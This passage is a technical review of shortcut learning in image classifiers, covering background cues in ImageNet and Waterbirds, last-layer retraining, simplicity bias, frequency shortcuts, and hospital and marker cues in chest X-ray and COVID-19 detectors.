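Using classifiers to define the distance and then testing classifiers with it looks circular. A simplified calculation shows why some decline is to be expected. Suppose that all class weights have length one, and that a background adds an amount *b* to the representation in the direction *w_j* of its own class. This raises the score of the background's class by *b* and that of the object's class by *b* (*w_i · w_j*), or *b* (1 − *D_ij*). The background's class therefore gains a lead of

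*b* − *b* (1 − *D_ij*) = *b D_ij*.

With *b* = 2, the object must overcome a lead of 0.4 at a distance of 0.2 and a lead of 2 at a distance of 1. The calculation leaves out the other 998 classes, but it suggests that a linear readout would produce this kind of decline whenever the representation contains evidence for the class that usually appears on that background.

Eight of the ten classifiers behind the distance measure were also among the 35 tested, so Bersch and colleagues checked whether those eight were responsible for the result. The average drop was 15.4 points for them and 13.3 for 21 models from unrelated families. They also recalculated the distances from one classifier at a time. For seven of the eight, the drop was about the same whether the distances came from the model's own weights (11.4 points) or from another's (11.1). ResNet-101 had a much larger drop with its own weights,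 but distances from its weights also produced large drops in the other models. When the researchers instead calculated distances from linear readouts trained on DINO, DINOv2 and MAE, three networks trained without labels, the average drop was 12.0 points.

The controls make it unlikely that the decline comes from testing models on their own weights. However, when Bersch and colleagues measured the distance between two classes by the similarity of their photographs in DINOv2's features, without training a readout, accuracy first fell as distance increased and then rose to about 2 points above its starting value. Accuracy also did not decline steadily with distance in the WordNet hierarchy or between class names in CLIP's text encoder. The result therefore applies to the differences that classifiers learn in order to separate ImageNet classes. Nobody has yet compared this distance with people's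 judgements of which objects look out of place.

### Patches that name the object when the network does not

When a background changes the prediction, the network may have failed to encode the object, or it may have encoded the object without that information reaching the readout. Bersch and colleagues looked for both failures in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that splits each image into 196 patches and classifies it from the CLS token. They also applied the network's own readout to every patch token, a technique called the logit lens, to get a predicted class for each patch. They counted the object as found if at least 20 patches were assigned its class.

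On 75,000 pasted pictures, the network was right 57.2% of the time. The table divides its errors.

| | Object found, answer wrong | Object not found |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all pictures | 14.1% | 28.7% |
| Patches naming the object in the end, average | about 54 | about 3.5 |
| Right class among the top five answers | 98.7% | 37% |
| Median rank of the right class | 2 | 9 |

In a third of the errors, a substantial part of the image still indicated the right object, and the right class was usually the runner-up. When the network classified an image correctly with strong support, the number of patches indicating the right object grew from about 2 to 142 over the layers. In these errors, it grew only to about 54. In the last layer, the patches shifted further towards the right object while the CLS token shifted away from it. Some of the CLS token's shift is a selection effect, because the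 group contains only images that the network misclassified.

Pictures in which the object was found but then lost do not explain most of the effect of distance, because their share changed only modestly as backgrounds became more distant. Most of the extra errors came from pictures in which the logit lens identified the object in few or no patches. The information may still have been present in the patch tokens, since the logit lens detects only what the existing readout can decode. A probe trained on those tokens might find more, but Bersch and colleagues did not try one.

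They did test whether the lost objects could be recovered. Their rule replaces the network's first answer with its second if three conditions hold:

- The patches supporting the second answer form a tighter cluster in the second-to-last layer.
- The two scores are close.
- The two classes are far apart by the distance measure.

The rule corrected 4,277 pictures with a lost object and 428 other errors, and it spoiled 456 correct answers. The net gain is

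(4,277 + 428 − 456) / 75,000 ≈ 5.7%,

or 5.7 percentage points of accuracy. This is an in-sample figure, because Bersch and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same 75,000 pictures. With the thresholds unchanged, the rule gained between 0.9 and 1.9 points in four other transformers. One of these has no CLS token and averages its patches instead, so the loss is not peculiar to the CLS token. In the smallest of the four, ViT-S/16, the rule spoiled more correct answers than it recovered lost objects, and the small gain came from other errors it happened to correct.

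The rule also benefits from how the pictures were made. Each pasted object occupies a single region, at most half the picture's width and height, so its patches form a tight cluster. The cluster might be a poorer guide in ordinary photographs. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the patches contained the information needed for some corrections. Bersch and colleagues did not alter the activations to find out what causes the loss, and they say the mechanism remains unknown.

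### When the background is good evidence

People also use context to recognise objects. Beery and colleagues report that when biologists cannot identify an animal in one camera-trap picture, they look at other frames from the same sequence. Xiao and colleagues, citing earlier research on vision, note that people use backgrounds and may need them when an object is blurred or distorted. They suspect that networks rely on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise the objects in most ImageNet pictures. Neither study measured how much people rely on the background.

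Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels and might go by grass and sand. A calculation with invented figures shows when that would be reasonable. Suppose that the appearance of the animal and the background provide independent evidence once the class is known. Then

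odds of cow against camel = (how much better the animal's appearance fits a cow) × (how much more common cows are on this background).

If camels are nine times as common as cows on sand, the background alone gives odds of 1 to 9 for a cow. In a clear photograph where the animal fits a cow 99 times better than a camel, the combined odds are 99/9, or 11 to 1 in favour of a cow. In a blurred photograph where the animal fits a cow only twice as well, the odds are 2/9, so "camel" is the better answer. Using the sand as evidence is correct in both cases. It becomes an error if the network gives the sand so much weight that it overrides a clear view of the animal, or if the network is used in a place where cows are common on sand. Classifiers for camera-trap photographs may have the second problem at new sites, since each site has its own mix of species.

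Some ImageNet objects are so small that a network has almost nothing but their surroundings to classify them by. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) removed one patch at a time from photographs and recorded how much a ViT's confidence in the correct class fell. They divided the largest drop caused by removing a patch outside the object's bounding box by the largest drop caused by removing one inside it. Among correctly classified images, the average ratio for a ViT trained on labels was 0.64, so the most important patch was usually on the object. The ratio was 3.35 for ping-pong balls and 3.84 for ice-hockey pucks.

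A ping-pong ball may take up a single patch, so it is sensible to use a player or a table to identify it. In other photographs, the influential patches covered a watermark, which has nothing to do with the object. The ratio can be high in both cases. It also depends on where annotators drew the box, which covers a few plants in one photograph of rapeseed and the whole field in another. Kang and colleagues therefore treat a high ratio as a sign that the network relies on something outside the box, which may or may not be spurious.

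Engineers can train a network to ignore the background by using pictures where the background does not predict the class. When Xiao and colleagues trained on objects placed on random backgrounds, accuracy on such pictures rose from 53.6% to 71.5%, but accuracy on original photographs fell from 86.0% to 73.2%. Part of the loss may come from training on pictures with pasted objects, but the network had also stopped using the background, a cue that is usually right.

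Roder and Schweighofer automated the approach. They trained a small network on a few hundred hand-marked images to separate objects from backgrounds, then recombined the two at random while training the classifier. Telling a model to ignore the background appears to be less reliable. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, was given that instruction and tested on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was still 16 percentage points below its overall accuracy.

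## Waterbirds: a network that encodes the bird but answers by the background

The background gap doesn't show whether a network encodes the object well enough to classify it without its surroundings. Waterbirds is better suited to this question because its makers controlled how often each kind of bird appears on each kind of background.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another collection. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. The scenes show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind are on the matching background.

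### Worst-group accuracy

The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background form four groups of training images.

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that ignores the bird and goes by the background classifies

(3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795 ≈ 95.0%

of these images correctly, but none of the 240 in the two mismatched groups. Average accuracy therefore says little about whether a network has learned to recognise the birds. Researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of the four groups, which is 0% for the background rule. The test set spreads each kind of bird equally over both backgrounds, so it has enough mismatched pictures to measure this. For average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their share of the training set.

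They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, and it reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. The network must have used the bird to some extent, since the background rule would have scored zero in the worst group. It also classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones. The worst-group figure depends on the training settings. A strong penalty on large weights lowered it to 21.3%, and later papers report around 70% to 75% for ordinary training.

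Sagawa and colleagues' remedy, group DRO, gives more weight during training to the groups with high loss. It raised worst-group accuracy to 91.4%, with an average of 93.5%. But group DRO changes the whole network, so this result does not show whether the representation improved or the readout made better use of the same representation.

### A new readout on the same features

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguished between the two possibilities. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds normally, froze it and discarded its readout. They recorded its 2,048 final activations for about 500 held-out images, divided equally among the four groups, and trained a new linear readout on them. Because there were more activations than images, they used a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. They repeated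 the fit ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the results.

The new readout raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a helpful cue when it matches the bird in 95% of the pictures. The earlier layers had not changed, so their representation already contained enough information about the bird to reach the higher worst-group accuracy.

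Another test suggests that the network itself probably used this information. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained network on the same birds against a plain grey background. With its original readout, its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on the full pictures. The network could use the bird, but a conflicting background often outweighed it. They also found that the class score for a full picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This matches the additive formula for the beach photograph, with the bird replacing the cow and the background replacing the sand. The ordinary readout gives the background too much weight, and training on balanced pictures reduces that weight.

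A low worst-group score doesn't always mean that a network has learned a shortcut. A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds could not have learned to associate water with waterbirds, yet its worst-group accuracy on the full pictures was just 75.2%, evidently because unfamiliar scenery also causes errors.

### Features learned from ImageNet

The network had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds, before it was trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues varied this earlier training to find out how much it mattered. They did the same for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and only about 1% of the training pictures show blond men. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

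| Training of the frozen network | Waterbirds, original readout | Waterbirds, new readout | CelebA, original readout | CelebA, new readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| The dataset only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

Most of the bird features came from ImageNet. A network that had never been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% with a new readout, while one trained only on Waterbirds reached 53.9%, barely better than guessing between two classes. The second network may have failed because 4,795 images are too few to learn about birds, or because the background cue kept it from learning about them. The CelebA results support the first explanation. A network trained only on CelebA's 162,770 training images encoded hair colour well, even though its original readout did badly on blond men.

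Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from random weights on small artificial pictures. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. The bottom half, which determined the label, showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top half matched the label in every training picture, the network relied completely on the top half and scored 0% in the worst group. A new readout could still separate the 7s from the 9s with 99% accuracy and did well on clothes, but it did poorly on cars and trucks.

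Even the success on clothes is weak evidence that the network had learned about clothes. The researchers trained a control network only on the 0s and 1s, then fitted a readout to its activations for the combined pictures. This readout reached 92.1% on clothes, about the same as the readout from the network that had seen clothes in training. Features learned for simple digits were apparently general enough to distinguish a coat from a dress. When the top half matched the label in only 95% or 99% of the training pictures, the networks encoded the bottom half better than the control did, for all three kinds of picture. So a few exceptions in the training data were enough for the networks to learn the harder cue.

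### What a new readout can and cannot repair

If ordinary training already produces good features, methods such as group DRO may mainly change the readout. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by fitting the same kind of new readout to networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% in the worst group and group DRO scored 90.6%. With new readouts, ordinary training scored 91.1% and group DRO 90%. On the six image and text datasets they examined, no special training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had new readouts.

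The choice of network and its earlier training mattered more. With a pretrained ConvNeXt, ordinary training followed by a new readout reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. On a 62-class set of satellite photographs, the same method reached only 50% in the worst region, though that was a record at the time. A new readout evidently leaves many errors on a harder task.

Retraining the readout also had a limited effect on the texture preference of ImageNet networks. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new readout for a ResNet-50 on stylised images, and its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, far short of the 81% produced by training the whole network. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. The texture preference must therefore depend largely on the earlier layers, which is consistent with Mummadi and colleagues' finding that adjusting constants throughout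 a network can change it.

The method also requires someone to know which cue is spurious and to collect pictures in which that cue doesn't predict the label. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a later variant that doesn't need balanced groups because it gives more weight to held-out training images with a high loss.

### How the first cue slows the learning of the second

Networks can also favour the bird over the background. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the Waterbirds task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird was the spurious cue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on the full pictures and 93.1% on the backgrounds alone, much like the original results. The network had come to rely on the bird because the bird usually predicted the background.

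How strongly training favours a second cue depends on what the first one leaves unexplained. If the network gives the right class a probability of *p*, the correction to the score is proportional to 1 − *p*. Suppose that a network has so far learned only the background rule, and gives the class that matches the background a probability of 0.95 on every training picture. The 4,555 matched pictures favour giving the background more weight and the 240 mismatched ones favour giving it less, so the total correction is

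4,555 × 0.05 − 240 × 0.95 ≈ 0,

and the background's weight stops changing. All the pictures favour giving the bird more weight, so those corrections add up:

4,555 × 0.05 + 240 × 0.95 ≈ 456.

At the start of training, when *p* was 0.5, the same sum was 4,795 × 0.5 ≈ 2,398. Learning the background first removed about four fifths of the pressure to learn the bird, and half of what remains comes from the 240 exceptions. Without any exceptions, *p* could approach 1 and the pressure would disappear. The calculation leaves out how the network forms the bird and background features, but it fits the results for the pictures with digits on top.

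The pressure also disappears if the network memorises the exceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues found signs of this. In Waterbirds, the representations of mismatched training pictures were distributed differently from those of new mismatched pictures. In CelebA, a new readout fitted to training pictures reached 80.7% accuracy in the worst group when the network had already been trained on the blond men among those pictures, and 89.0% when it had not.

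### Cues that are easy to extract

A network can also rely on one cue over another because it is easier to extract. Simplicity bias is the tendency to rely on simple features and ignore more complex ones that predict the label equally well or better. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied this bias with artificial images that each combined one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on these images and used linear probes to measure how well each network encoded each property.

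They first probed untrained networks with random weights. Colour was the easiest property to decode, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on pictures in which each of two properties predicted the label perfectly. The networks encoded colour better than shape when those two were paired, and shape better than texture. In some layers of AlexNet, the less well encoded property was even harder to decode than before training, although it predicted every label.

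The dominant property was thus the one that had been easier to decode at the start. Two pairs of properties are a small sample, but the order was the same in both networks. Shape dominated texture here, whereas texture dominates in cue-conflict tests of ImageNet networks, so which cue is easier to decode must depend on the images.

In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen tested an easy cue against a harder but more reliable one. The inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones rather than pictures. A single linear layer could extract the easy cue from the first half of the list, while the hard cue, in the second half, required at least one more layer. The hard cue predicted the label 90% of the time, and they varied the reliability of the easy one. In some cases, the easy cue suppressed the hard one despite being less reliable.

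### Frequency shortcuts

Some cues that networks learn easily are hard for people to notice. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which the low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness and the high frequencies describe fine detail. A network has learned a frequency shortcut when it bases its answers on a few of these frequencies even though others would work better.

Earlier studies mostly looked for such shortcuts in pictures of everyday objects. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined tasks where fine patterns matter more than outlines, such as classifying tissue samples, textiles and types of ground. They trained a ResNet-50 from random weights, then removed one narrow band of frequencies at a time from the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. Most of the accuracy depended on a few of the lowest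 frequencies.

Şirin and colleagues then removed the lowest frequencies from the training and test images and trained new networks. Accuracy improved by up to 10% on the ordinary test sets and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog, which mainly disturbs low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the improvement was only 0.6%. Relying on the shortcut had therefore lowered accuracy even on images like the training images, whereas the background rule in Waterbirds classifies 95% of such images correctly.

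Şirin and colleagues suggest that the low frequencies carry shading and camera effects, which are easy to learn, while the useful detail is spread over many high frequencies. Removing the low frequencies also changes the images' overall brightness and contrast, which could make training easier for other reasons. The effect persisted with other networks and training settings, so it is unlikely to be specific to one training setup.

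### Cues that are reliable early in training

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, asked whether it matters at what point in training a cue is reliable. They added a faint texture to each CIFAR-10 picture, using one texture for each of the ten classes, and varied how often the texture matched the object during early training. They then continued training on pictures in which the texture was a very reliable cue. The table shows how two small convolutional networks, on average, classified test pictures in which object and texture conflicted.

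| Texture matched the object in early training | Object answers after early training | Texture answers after early training | Object answers, one more pass | Texture answers, one more pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

In the third row, the networks mostly relied on texture, even though it had indicated the wrong class in a quarter of the training pictures and the object had always indicated the right one. This is the stronger form of simplicity bias, in which a network relies on an easier cue over a more reliable one. The objects were hard for these networks to recognise. Even after training in which the texture was useless, they recognised only 30.5% of them.

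Early training with an unreliable texture did little to keep the networks from relying on texture later. After one pass through the new training data, they answered mostly by texture, and after 48 passes they answered by texture for every picture. Blurring or otherwise degrading the early training pictures did not help either if the texture still predicted the class. Park and colleagues conclude that the cue has to stay unreliable throughout training.

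They also ran, in effect, the reverse of the Waterbirds experiment: they trained new readouts on biased pictures while keeping the representations fixed. They used seven representations, from raw pixels to features from DINOv2 and a version of CLIP. When texture matched the object only by chance in the training pictures, the readouts identified the correct object in 56.9% of the conflicting pictures. When it always matched, they identified the object in 11.4% and the texture in 85.5%. Because the representations didn't change, the readout alone was enough to create the shortcut.

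## Chest X-rays classified by the hospital they came from

Hospitals differ both in their X-ray equipment and in how ill their patients are, so medical archives contain unplanned pairings similar to the deliberate pairings of birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied the consequences in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

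Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. The labels also differed, because the program that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

### How a hospital becomes a cue

Medical studies usually score a classifier by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease higher than a randomly chosen one without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The figures in this table are invented.

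| Invented example | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 360 | 640 |
| Hospital B | 40 | 960 |

Suppose that a network ignores the lungs and gives every picture from A a higher score than every picture from B. Since 90% of the pneumonia cases are at A and 60% of the other patients are at B, it ranks 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the pairs correctly. In another 42%, both pictures come from the same hospital and tie, so

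AUC = 0.54 + 0.42 / 2 = 0.75.

Within either hospital, the same network has an AUC of 0.5.

Even a network that uses the appearance of the lungs can be more accurate if it also uses signs of the hospital, just as a classifier of cows and camels can be more accurate if it uses sand in the background. If a faint shadow is three times as common with pneumonia as without it, the odds of pneumonia given that shadow are about 1.7 to 1 at hospital A (3 × 360/640) and 1 to 8 at hospital B (3 × 40/960). At a third hospital, the network's adjustment for the site would depend on whether the X-rays looked more like A's or B's.

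### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech and colleagues trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai, or both. They used X-rays from Indiana only for testing. The table gives the AUCs.

| Training data | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both together | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
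| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined test set, but within each hospital it did no better than a network trained there alone. The extra score came from comparing X-rays from different hospitals. A rule that ranked X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the same set. By a rough calculation from the published figures, about three quarters of the comparisons pair a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai with an X-ray without pneumonia from NIH, and the network must have ranked at least 98% of those pairs correctly.

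The jointly trained network's score of 0.931 on the combined set overstated how well it recognised pneumonia. In Indiana it scored 0.815, the highest of the three networks, although the 39 pneumonia cases there are too few to rank them reliably.

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. Some of the evidence came from the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough on their own to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

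Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network could also distinguish portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one manufacturer's machines stored images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues noticed the reversed images only when they looked through the X-rays afterwards.

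These tests show that the X-rays contain information about which hospital they came from, but not that the pneumonia network encoded or used it, because the experimenters had trained the other networks specifically to extract it. Zech and colleagues found stronger evidence of use when they varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital. Each version of the experiment included 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

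| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network's score on the two training hospitals rose with the difference between their pneumonia rates, whichever hospital had the higher rate. A network that ignored the hospital should have scored about the same in every version. The scores in Indiana fell, but their confidence intervals are wide and overlap.

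### COVID-19 detectors trained on two collections

Early COVID-19 detectors had this problem in an extreme form. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of dataset several published detectors had used. The 408 positive X-rays came from a collection of figures from scientific papers and other online images, and the 112,120 negatives came from NIH. Every difference between the two collections, whether in cropping, lettering or patients' posture, therefore predicted the label perfectly. Unlike Waterbirds, this dataset had no exceptions to the match between source and label.

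The network did well on new X-rays from the same two collections but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained it on the Spanish X-rays, expecting fewer misleading cues because the positives and negatives came from the same region. It again did well on similar X-rays and poorly on the other dataset. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two sets covered different periods.

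A drop like this can have other causes. The positive X-rays taken from papers may have shown unusually clear disease, whereas the Spanish patients were labeled by laboratory tests, and some who tested positive may have had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. Using simpler networks did not reduce it either. These checks make shortcuts the most likely explanation, but they do not show which cues the networks used.

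### The horse and the copyright tag

One way to look for such cues is to map how much each pixel contributed to an answer. In the best-known example, which involves photographs of horses, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs, in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. It was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises local image patterns statistically, but it recognised horses about as well as a deep network did.

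They drew the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method starts from the score for a class and works backwards through the model, dividing each value among the inputs that produced it. If *R_p* is the share that reaches pixel *p* and *f(x)* is the score for image *x*, then

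Σ_p *R_p* = *f(x)*.

The largest shares fell on the horse and rider for the deep network, but on the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a small line of text in that corner naming their source. Few people look through thousands of pictures closely enough to notice that this text is typical of the horse photographs.

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures to test the cue that the map suggested. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's evidence for "horse" but hardly affected the deep network. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

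The deep network also had a shortcut, which the researchers missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand and found only after grouping similar maps automatically. They had padded the edges of the photographs to make them square, and around aeroplanes this padding was usually plain blue sky. The network had learned to use such borders as evidence for "aeroplane", and a different kind of padding strongly affected its output.

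### From a map to an edited X-ray

DeGrave and colleagues used a related method on their COVID-19 detectors. It blends from a reference X-ray without COVID-19 to the X-ray being classified and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. The resulting maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm.

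They also trained an image generator to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. It altered the markers and borders, but also the opacity of the lungs, which the disease changes too. The detectors could therefore use genuine signs of COVID-19 as well as the shortcuts.

DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray to confirm the cues. The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 in the negative X-ray, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 in the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect than the markers on the negative X-ray, and none did on the positive one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive collection, raised the log odds by 6.57. These results from individual examples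 show that the detectors could use the cues, but not how often their answers depended on them.

An influence map cannot replace such an edit, because it shows which part of an image influenced the classifier but not which property of that part. *Mask of Truth*, which tested medical classifiers by covering parts of the image, warns that a network may focus on the correct region of an eye photograph but use the wrong feature there. Maps are also poorly suited to cues spread over the whole picture, like the hospital signatures in Zech and colleagues' X-rays. They have no obvious place to show sharpness or contrast, yet *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that these two properties alone could separate positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, another public COVID-19 dataset, though not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled.

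Edits to an image can also mislead, as the blacked-out squares on the flatworm did, and random patches only partly guard against this. *RoentMod* uses an image generator to add a disease to a normal X-ray. When it added one disease, existing classifiers also gave higher probabilities for others. The classifiers may have learned which diseases occur together, but the increase could also be because some diseases look alike on an X-ray, or because the generator added more than it was meant to.

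Testing at another hospital doesn't expose every shortcut either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in both datasets. The difference in patients' positions also occurred in both. Such cues may therefore explain some of the performance that the networks kept at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance reflected the disease itself, which is reasonable, but they inferred this rather than measuring it directly.

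### Diet from a knee X-ray

Networks can even predict facts that seem unrelated to an X-ray. Hill and colleagues trained networks on knee X-rays from a large American study of osteoarthritis to predict whether the patients avoided beer or refried beans. Dartmouth Health, where several of the researchers work, reported in *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that the predictions were surprisingly accurate. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a commentary on the misleading language of artificial intelligence, calls the accuracy for beans moderate and the accompanying influence maps spurious.

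The researchers pointed to differences in equipment and markings between clinical sites. If people near one site eat fewer beans, a network can predict diet by recognising the site. The networks could also learn to predict the year of an X-ray, and attempts to remove such cues had little success because the networks found others. Some cues may not be technical, since a knee also gives some indication of a person's sex, age and weight, which may be related to diet. Accurate prediction was therefore not evidence that beer or beans leave a sign in the knee. A network trained to detect arthritis would not necessarily use the same cues.

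### Whether current medical models use what they encode

Many medical classifiers now consist of a small readout on top of a foundation model, a large network that someone else trained on many images. These models still encode where an image was made. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) tested five of them on images of the same tissue slides from several scanners. In four of the models, the representations visibly grouped the images by scanner rather than by specimen. Because the tissue was the same, the differences between scanners cannot have come from the patients. Additional training to suppress the scanner's influence made results more consistent across scanners and improved the prediction of EGFR status, a property of tumours.

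There is also evidence that site information leads to errors. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) cites a study by de Jong and colleagues in which all ten pathology models strongly represented the medical centre, and their errors were linked to confounding images from the same centre. A successful probe alone would be weaker evidence, because *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that probes could identify the site of a brain scan even from a network that had not been pretrained.

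The same distinction matters for demographic information. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a linear readout on a frozen chest X-ray model recovered demographic attributes better than experienced radiologists could. To test whether classifiers need such information, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, removed it from the representations of 230,697 X-rays. For a patient attribute *a*, they calculated

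*x′* = *x* − *x̂(a)*,

where *x* is the representation and *x̂(a)* is the part of it that a linear regression predicts from the attribute. They then trained new readouts on *x* and *x′* to detect ten chest findings and compared the AUCs.

| Attribute | AUC for decoding the attribute | Loss of AUC for chest findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
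| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of the 24 attributes to decode, but removing it barely reduced performance. Removing heart failure reduced performance the most, although the models encoded it less clearly. How strongly an attribute was statistically linked to a finding explained about half of the variation in these losses. Heart failure can itself cause fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart, so using signs of it is not necessarily a shortcut.

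The small losses from removing sex and race do not prove that the original readouts did not use them. Kim and colleagues trained a new readout after each removal, and it could have relied on other information instead. The removal was also only linear, and a small non-linear network could still decode sex from what remained with an AUC of 0.97. In a smaller test with non-linear removal, however, heart failure and age still mattered most and sex and race least.

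Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found a larger effect of demographic information using a different measure, how often a readout called patients with disease healthy. They removed linearly decodable age, sex and race together from the representations of two foundation models and trained new readouts. With BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and captions, the rate was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group before the removal, and 5.4 points higher after it. With RAD-DINO, trained on X-rays, this gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points.

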